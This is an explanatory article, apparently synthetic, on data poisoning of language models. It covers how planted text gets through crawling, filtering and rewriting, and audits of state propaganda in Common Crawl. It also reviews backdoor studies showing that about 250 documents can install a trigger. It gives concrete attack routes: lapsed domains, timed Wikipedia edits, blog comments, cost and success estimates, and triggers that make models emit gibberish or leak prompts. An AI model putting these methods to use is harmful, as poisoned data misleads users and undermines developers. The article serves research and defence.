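# Data poisoning and what language models learn: where their knowledge comes from, who can alter it, and whether that can steer public narratives

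## How a language model comes to know things

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change what the model says or does. A language model is the program at the core of a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. It takes in text and produces more text, and it learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. Almost anyone can publish a web page, so governments, companies, activists and pranksters all have some chance of getting their words into the collection. How much those words affect a chatbot's answers depends on how training turns documents into knowledge, and on whether the chatbot answers from that knowledge or from pages it looks up when asked.

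### Tokens, weights and training

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

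Training sets the weights. A training program runs through document after document and, at every position, compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, give the standard formula for the total error, which for a single document is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, tᵢ for the token at position i, and P for the probability that the model gave to that token after seeing the earlier ones. A token that the model rated at one chance in two adds 0.69 to the total, and a token it rated at one in a hundred adds 4.6. After each batch of text the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the total.

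The training objective does not measure truth. A model can still learn to separate true statements from false ones, because false statements tend to appear near other false statements and using this pattern improves prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer network. The network memorised individual associations within a few training steps and learned to tell true from false only much later. In this experiment, the "true" answer was the one that appeared most often with a given subject. Real models are far more complicated, but the result gives a reason to expect that a model could treat a falsehood as fact if it is repeated often enough.

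Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from the whole collection. Post-training, a series of smaller stages, then turns it into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI has published the complete recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then training on 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the model for long documents. In post-training, the model imitated sample answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and practised tasks that earned a reward for good results. For the larger model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

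Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge, so it can alter both what the model knows and how it behaves. Lin therefore rejects the idea that post-training is a filter added to a neutral store of knowledge.

### What training sets contain

Developers build many training sets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Olmo 3, a modern model, depends heavily on this archive through its training set, Dolma 3.

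| Source | Share of documents available | Share of tokens used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 97.0% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their formulas | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.067% | 0.04% |

The columns differ partly because academic PDFs are long, and partly because the developers discarded the web pages that their quality filter ranked lowest and used the highest-ranked ones up to seven times. Earlier filtering and removing duplicates had cut the archive from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Any share of a training set therefore needs to be reported with its unit and the stage of processing at which it was measured.

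Two other open training sets, DCLM and FineWeb, contain only Common Crawl pages, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Changing one in every thousand Common Crawl pages would affect more of Dolma 3's available documents than Wikipedia supplies, although Wikipedia is prominent in public discussion of what chatbots know.

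None of these figures describes GPT, Gemini or Claude, because the leading developers do not publish their mixtures. Even developers who release a model's weights often withhold the pretraining data. *OLMo* (2024) criticized this practice, and Ettinger and colleagues repeated the criticism nearly two years later. The open datasets are the best available guide to a web-based mixture, but outsiders cannot check how closely the closed ones resemble them.

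### How a model learns a fact

A language model rarely learns a fact from a single appearance in its training data. Lee and colleagues review two 2024 studies of this. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies and found that adding paraphrases raised the share of facts memorised from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts during pretraining and found that each exposure added a little knowledge, which then decayed.

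Lee and colleagues next tested which kinds of variety help. They took 36 documents too recent to be in the Olmo 2 models' training data (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) and added them over 100 training steps. Some models received the original text repeatedly, some received paraphrases, and some received the same content rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. Every group received the same number of tokens on the subject. In the setup closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-weight model began at 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts. Repetition raised its score to 37.2%, paraphrases to 37.5%, and the rewritten formats alone to 42.3%, although these contained the exact target phrases less often. The gains were modest but grew with model size, and the smallest model gained little. Models seem to learn a claim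 better when it appears in many kinds of writing than when it is merely copied.

A model's knowledge of a fact depends partly on how often the fact appears in its training data. According to *LMEnt* (2025), when the fact appears during training and how documents name its subject may also affect whether the model learns or forgets it.

A language model can lose facts it has learned as it is trained on new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each statement in two formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact. Varied wording in the later facts protected the earlier ones, but varying the wording of an earlier fact had no clear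 effect on whether that fact was retained. These rates should not be applied to pretraining, which mixes documents instead of teaching one fact at a time. Another finding may matter more for poisoning, because it shows that a claim can leave a trace in a model's weights after it disappears from the model's answers. In 54 cases, the model trained on repetition failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's probability remained.

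Language models are least accurate on rare subjects. Kandpal and colleagues had shown by 2023 that accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention its subject. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues measured this pattern by asking 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checking whether the references existed. In the 16 models best suited to comparison, the number of weights and the amount of scholarly literature on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The amount of literature stood in for the topic's presence in the training data, which is unknown. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when recall fails, a model often produces a fluent falsehood instead of indicating uncertainty. A false statement that a model produces with confidence and that no one planted is usually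 called a hallucination.

A model may fail to answer a question even though it has stored the relevant fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage by giving models the original Wikipedia text up to the point where a fact appears, and recall by asking ordinary questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning before the answer. Rare facts were stored nearly as well as popular ones but were much harder to recall. Developers probably favour Wikipedia as a source, so the storage figure is weak evidence of how well models store claims from obscure websites.

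### Why a fact carries no label

Smith and colleagues attribute their results to crowding. A model is trained on far more facts than it has separate dimensions to represent them, so the facts overlap. Retrieving one fact brings interference from the others, and the model can recall it if training has made its signal strong enough. A bigger model has more dimensions, so there is less interference. The researchers' data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

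Some parts of the network matter more than others for recalling a fact. The standard account, summarised in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), comes from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022. In their example, one part of a middle layer responds to the internal representation of "Eiffel Tower", and the next part supplies information that makes "Paris" likely. But research cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that knowing where a fact seems to be located, based on this kind of tracing, is almost no help in predicting where an edit will succeed. The paper adds that other components of the network also hold a good share of the facts. Edits that appear to replace a fact may only override it with a stronger signal. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that when the amplified signals created by two common editing methods were removed, the original knowledge was still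 there.

A weight is a number that countless documents have pushed up or down during training, and it affects countless answers. Training doesn't record which documents changed it. Outside the model, developers can keep records of provenance, meaning where each piece of training data came from and how they handled it. Data attribution has to work backwards from a given output to estimate which documents contributed to it.

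### Two routes from a page to an answer

Calderon and colleagues illustrate how a chatbot's recall can fail using the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (the answer is Oasis).

On the first route, the chatbot answers without looking anything up. The weights turn the question's tokens into probabilities, and "Oasis" gets the highest probability if training on pages about the band has left a strong enough association. The direction of the association matters, because a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

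The second route is retrieval. Software around the model runs a search, fetches a few pages and inserts their text into the prompt before the model answers. The model still predicts one token after another, but its prompt now includes a page about the Boardwalk. Lin calls what is stored in the weights parametric memory and what is supplied in the prompt contextual memory. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so if the same model is asked tomorrow without the pages, it can use only what it learned in training.

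A hoaxer might publish a page that credits another band. To influence answers through the model's weights, the page has to reach an archive, pass the filters and compete with every accurate page on the subject, and it can affect only models trained afterwards. To influence them through retrieval, it has to rank well in a search on the day someone asks. That effect is immediate and ends when the page drops out of the results. Text in the prompt can strongly affect answers. O'Neill and colleagues tested their small model on invented facts, most of which contradicted common knowledge. It gave acceptable answers to 4% of questions unaided and 91% with the fact in the prompt. The test included no rival page disputing the fact, though a live search might return one.

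Large language model (LLM) grooming means publishing text in bulk so that chatbots will absorb it in training or cite it in answers. It is most likely to work in a data void, a question on which so little reliable text exists that a few pages can dominate.

### Poisoning, slant and accident

Whether altered training data counts as poisoned depends on intent. Graf and colleagues distinguish two broad aims: reaching the model's users with particular claims, narratives or recommendations, and damaging the model itself, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense. The poison rate is the share of the training text that the poisoner planted, counted in tokens or documents.

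Some poisoning installs a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally. Other poisoning needs no trigger and shifts answers to ordinary questions. A systematic shift is called a slant, or bias. A model can also become slanted without poisoning, simply because one side of a dispute wrote more than the other.

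Accidental contamination is text in the training data that distorts a model's behaviour, although nobody put it there for that purpose. In the familiar case, questions from a published test of AI ability end up on web pages that are then used as training data, and the next model scores better than it should. Developers search for exact copies of test questions, but *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) shows that slightly altered copies get past such searches and still help a model memorise the original.

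### The memorisation test

Because the training data of the leading models is not public, researchers often check it indirectly, by giving a model the opening of a known passage and seeing whether it reproduces the rest. The usual version, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), supplies 50 tokens and looks for an exact match over the next 50. A study described in *state media control influences large language models*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, applied the same idea to propaganda. It used memorised phrases as a sign that commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or selects, whether or not it is labelled.

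When a model reproduces a passage from its training data, the match is weak evidence of memorisation if the passage was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such guesses succeed in Olmo 2, whose training data are public. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training set with 5,000 written after the set closed. When the model had to complete only ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate on the later passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long match is good evidence of memorisation, provided researchers have run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen.

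All of those passages were in the training data, yet the model completed only 0.74% of them. A model's failure to complete a passage is therefore no evidence that the passage was absent from its training data.

A match between a model's output and a web page does not show that the model learned the text from that page. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages that a model could complete from its training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted near-matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies should count as having been in the training data. On that definition, a completed passage is still evidence that the model saw the content, but not evidence of which page it came from.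 In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed 60–65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. If a hundred newspapers lightly rewrote a ministry's sentence, a model could therefore memorise it from any mixture of the original and the rewrites. A model that can recite the sentence may still give quite different answers when a user asks about its subject.

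## How planted text gets into a training set

A planted passage has to get through several steps before any model trains on it. Someone must publish it on a page that a crawler visits, and software must extract it from the page's code. The extracted text must then pass filters for language and quality and not be removed as a duplicate. Some developers also have another model rewrite what remains. In most poisoning experiments, researchers skip these steps by putting the planted text straight into the training data, then measure its effect on the model.

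### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get planted material into a real dataset, one for collections of images and one for Wikipedia.

The makers of large image datasets usually publish only web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, or of the larger COYO-700M.

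The researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the collection) in a private copy of LAION-400M for each error they wanted to cause, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack worked for 60% of the targets. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them. They found one domain that had changed owners and begun serving different images, but these were only advertisements.

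Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead. Its editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken during those minutes keeps it permanently. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Using these estimates and records of how quickly editors undo changes, Carlini and colleagues calculated that well-timed edits could have ended up in the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits. They expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

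Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. They also added an option to the most popular download tool to reject images that fail the check. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, so the check also rejects many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The makers of LAION-400M therefore left the check optional. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

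Neither remedy works for Common Crawl. A hash shows whether a file still matches a trusted copy, but nobody has a trusted copy of the open web. The web as a whole also has no editors who revert bad changes.

### What the crawler fetches

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, adds 3–5 billion pages to its archive each month. A site's owner can ask Common Crawl's crawler to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which lists which crawlers may visit and which pages they may access. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally follow the file.

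Reputable news sites use robots.txt to block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. The gap has grown quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of reputable sites blocked any AI crawler. The researchers did not examine any training set, so the effect on models is an inference. If crawlers obey robots.txt, new crawls will contain less of the accurate reporting and nearly as much of the false reporting as before, so a planted claim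 will compete with fewer accurate reports.

Whether Common Crawl captures planted text also depends on how the site builds its pages. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it and does not run the scripts that a browser would run. If a script loads the article, the saved page will not include it.

The best evidence of planted text reaching the archive comes from tools that opponents of AI have built to hinder crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tracked the output of several such tools. Some are "tarpits", which lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated nonsense. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors. The researchers identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such material. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them between January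 and June 2026. The other five failed to get such material archived. One site blocked AI crawlers, for example, one relied on scripts, and one returned only messages that the crawler was making too many requests. The tools' developers ran all three successful addresses, so the study found no case in which an ordinary website owner had used a tool and got its output archived.

Other website owners write for AI systems openly, in files named llms.txt that summarise the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of an AI system that reads them.

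### From the archive to the training mix

Developers first run an extractor, a program that pulls the main text out of a page's code and discards menus and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared two extractors with the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, and models trained on either extractor's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of standard tests. Developers choose an extractor for gains like these, but their choice also affects which parts of a page can reach a model. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's extractor treated long lists of links as navigation and dropped them, while the method for C4, an older training set from Google, kept them.

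The filters come next. Ettinger and colleagues published how many web documents remained after each step in making Olmo 3's pretraining data, starting from 104 crawls that ended in December 2024.

| Step | Documents left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Archived web pages | 252.6 billion | |
| Rule-based filters and English only | 38.8 billion | 15% |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion | 33% |
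| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion | 77% |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion | 99% |
| Selected for the final mix | 3.15 billion | 33% |

About 1.2% of the archived documents reached the final mix. A distinct English page was much more likely to be included, because the archive holds many captures of the same pages and a lot of text in other languages.

The rules in the first step remove documents from blocked addresses, documents that are very short or very long, and documents full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. For the last step, the developers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a set of explanations, sample instructions and chatbot conversations. Pages that resemble that set get high quality scores. The developers then ranked pages within each of 24 topics, and gave science and software a much larger share than these topics have on the web.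 None of these steps compares a page's claims with the facts. The rules also discard good writing. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that a conventional set of such rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that a separate classifier had rated high quality.

Removing duplicates limits what an attacker gains by pasting the same text in many places. Olmo 3's developers kept one copy of each document and cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words of English. Most comments are shorter than that. The developers also kept only the most recently crawled version of near-identical pages, so a page with a newly added comment could replace the earlier version without it.

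Zhang and colleagues tested whether filters catch deliberate errors. They checked 322 documents from a tool called Poison Fountain by hand and found an invented fact, broken logic or a similar defect in 68.0% of them. They then ran the tool's output through reconstructions of four published pipelines. The code pipeline kept 93.6% of the planted code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Defects were nearly as common after filtering (65.2%) as before (66.5%).

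For ordinary text, the share kept depended heavily on the pipeline. C4's pipeline kept 50.8% of the Poison Fountain text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM's kept 0.1%. Most of the losses came from a rule that most words must contain a letter. It removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, which the planted text resembled, so the planted text was not removed because of its errors. In another test, the researchers generated nonsense pages and changed one feature of their layout at a time. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended in full stops and 16.4% when they did not.

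The same team confirmed that such text had entered FineWeb, a published training set. Common Crawl had archived 36 pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes in two of its 2025 crawls. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents drawn from those crawls and found one of the 36, a page of scrambled sentences that FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. That rate of 2.8% is close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that the reconstructed pipeline kept.

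### The odds for a public comment

Many web pages accept comments from readers, so an attacker can plant text without owning a website. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extractor that Olmo 3's developers had used. It preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. The researchers then applied that project's filters. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which makes 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three stages gives

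0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Earlier experiments had found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this within the reach of automated commenting software.

The figure of 190,000 counts pages drawn at random from the crawl, nearly all of which have no comments. An attacker who went only to pages with comments would need about 6,300 posts, if every post succeeded. But in a larger scan, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

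The estimate may also be too high for other reasons. The researchers posted nothing on live websites. They tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common commenting platform, with default settings. Their formula doesn't account for spam filters, moderators who delete comments, or the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment appears.

The estimate also rests on a single set of filters, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how much filters can differ. But Zhang and colleagues planted whole pages, whereas a comment passes or fails with the page around it. This may explain why the wording of the comments made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than pages with planted ones. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds,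 using the filters' decisions as feedback, the comments did not pass significantly more often.

The estimate is therefore best treated as a rough order of magnitude for one open pipeline. It does show that text planted in comments can get into training data, which nobody had measured before. It is unknown how the leading companies' own crawlers and filters handle comments.

### Why advertisements fail

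Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertising does not get text into Common Crawl, although anyone with money can place words on thousands of sites through an automated exchange. The advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs a script that holds an auction for the slot, and Common Crawl runs no scripts. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. They found that 92.9% were empty placeholders, and they found no text advertisements.

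A crawler that does run scripts would collect hardly any more ad text. When the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with one, 75.9% of the ad slots contained a frame loaded from another site, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading such a frame's contents. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of topic links generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

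The study left out sponsored articles and other paid material that a site's owner approves. These often appear on the page as ordinary text, so the finding does not apply to them.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Machine-written text is already common in the later stages of training. According to Ettinger and colleagues' figures, synthetic sources, including a set of questions and answers generated from Reddit, made up more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining data.

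Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects planted text. They took pages that had passed every filter, inserted four kinds of it, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
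| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's question after a trigger | The repeated words | 1.0% |

The model paraphrased the claims along with everything else, preserving their meaning, but usually dropped the odd strings of characters that served as triggers. In the second row, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of cases, but without its trigger it no longer forms a backdoor.

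If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker who needed 250 documents with the trigger intact would have to target about 2.8 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting is much less effective against propaganda, which consists of fluent claims and needs no trigger. Paraphrasing might even help a model learn a false claim, because models tend to learn a fact better from varied wording, though Graf and colleagues did not test this.

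### Archived pages and learned pages

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, has searched Common Crawl for propaganda from Russian and Chinese operations. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, describes the work. DFRLab also ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, to see whether any of the propaganda had reached a model.

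The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes propaganda in bulk. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by providing a complete directory of its pages, and it has been adding pages much faster than Common Crawl has been archiving them.

DFRLab's audit does not justify its confidence that this concentration of propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy. Forty thousand pages are a tiny share of an archive that grows by billions of pages a month, and the lab could not test whether any model had learned from them. Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023, before nearly all of the material existed. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, so it could contain only the beginning of the surge. A small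 number of pages might still matter in a data void, where little else has been written on the topic.

For older material the lab could run the test, and the results varied.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
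| Articles on sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Archived without their text | Not reproduced |
| Press release on a Glassbridge site about a Chinese state television documentary | Archived with its text | Reproduced almost word for word |

The match with the article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, is long enough to be good evidence that the model trained on that text, though not necessarily on that page. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving probably caused the match. But Meta removes duplicates before training, so 17 captures of one page may have counted as one, and copies on other websites could have contributed as much. The same doubt applies to the press release, since companies distribute press releases to many sites at once.

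Whether planted text gets archived can depend heavily on web design. Scripts load the articles on Glassbridge's sites, so Common Crawl archived those pages empty, just as it archives empty slots where automated advertising would appear. The paid press releases on the same sites are part of the page's code, so Common Crawl archived their text.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that the operation has made little progress with language models. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, as Olmo 2 did with nearly all of the Wikipedia passages in the test described earlier. A model can learn the gist of a repeated claim without being able to recite any article that made it.

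Entering Common Crawl is therefore only the first of several steps a page must pass to reach a training set, and even a page that gets there rarely teaches a model a fact by itself. The count of archived Pravda pages measures how much propaganda is available to developers who do little filtering. DFRLab expects smaller companies and makers of open-weight models to be the most exposed.

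## How few documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger

A few hundred planted documents can be enough to install a backdoor in a language model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training text, and so would need far more documents for a bigger model. In a 2025 experiment on 72 models, 250 documents were enough at every size tested, even where they made up less than two millionths of the training text.

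### How a model learns a backdoor

A model learns a backdoor the way it learns anything else, by predicting text. The planted documents contain the trigger followed by the kind of text the attacker wants the model to produce, such as gibberish. After training on enough of these documents, the model produces that kind of text in response to the trigger alone.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how triggers work inside a model. The researchers used models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. They copied internal signals from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much each signal raised the probability of the new language. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Of the ten components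 that mattered most for a trigger, three to six were also among the top ten for ordinary French or German text, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor seems to have attached a new cue to an ability the model already had. That might help explain why backdoors take so few examples to learn, though the study did not test this and covered only language switching.

Researchers test a backdoor both with and without its trigger. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Prompts without the trigger, and sometimes with a similar phrase, show whether the model still behaves normally. When the planted behaviour is gibberish, they use perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is:

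perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and the sum is the same error that training reduces. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens had a typical probability of one in a hundred. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than random text.

### The fixed-share assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of poisoning measured as a share of the training data, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted text. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training and checked which effects of the poisoning remained.

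Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect. One backdoor made some of the chatbots produce gibberish every time the trigger was in the prompt, while their output without it was as fluent as that of unpoisoned models. A second backdoor made models repeat their prompts, which can contain private instructions, and it worked better on larger models. A third attack, which used no trigger, shifted the models' answers to comparison questions. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

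Poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take 5.9 billion poisoned tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach a 0.1% share through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the first OLMo training set, and well-timed edits might alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which gives about 0.27% of the total. The argument is weaker for newer training sets such as Olmo 3's, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the pretraining tokens and the same calculation gives about 0.0026%.

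The team also tested the gibberish backdoor at smaller shares. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, the lowest share they tried. Every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so these results cannot show whether the backdoor's survival depended on the share of planted text or the absolute amount. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the amount of clean text while holding the planted text fixed.

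### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran that experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, carried it out with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It was the largest study of data poisoning at the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

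The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

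The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poison rate was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

which is about one token in 619,000. The table gives the results for 250 documents, with the rise in perplexity read from the charts that Anthropic published. A rise of more than 50 already means clearly degraded text.

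| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poison rate | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

The backdoor worked in models of every size, though if anything it was weakest in the smallest, where poisoned documents made up the largest share of the training data. With 500 planted documents, its strength was nearly the same across the four sizes, and with 100 it failed in all of them. The charts suggest that the runs with 100 ended too early, because perplexity in the two largest models began to climb only after about 100 to 125 planted documents.

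In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the extra clean text might have weakened the backdoor while the extra weights offset that effect. The runs that kept model size fixed and used half or twice the usual text help to rule this out. In those runs, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents, whatever the amount of clean text. But they covered only a fourfold range of text and only the two smaller model sizes.

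Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended almost entirely on how many planted examples the model had seen. But the model needed more planted examples when many of them shared a batch, the group of texts the program processes before each change to the weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight changes to learn the behaviour.

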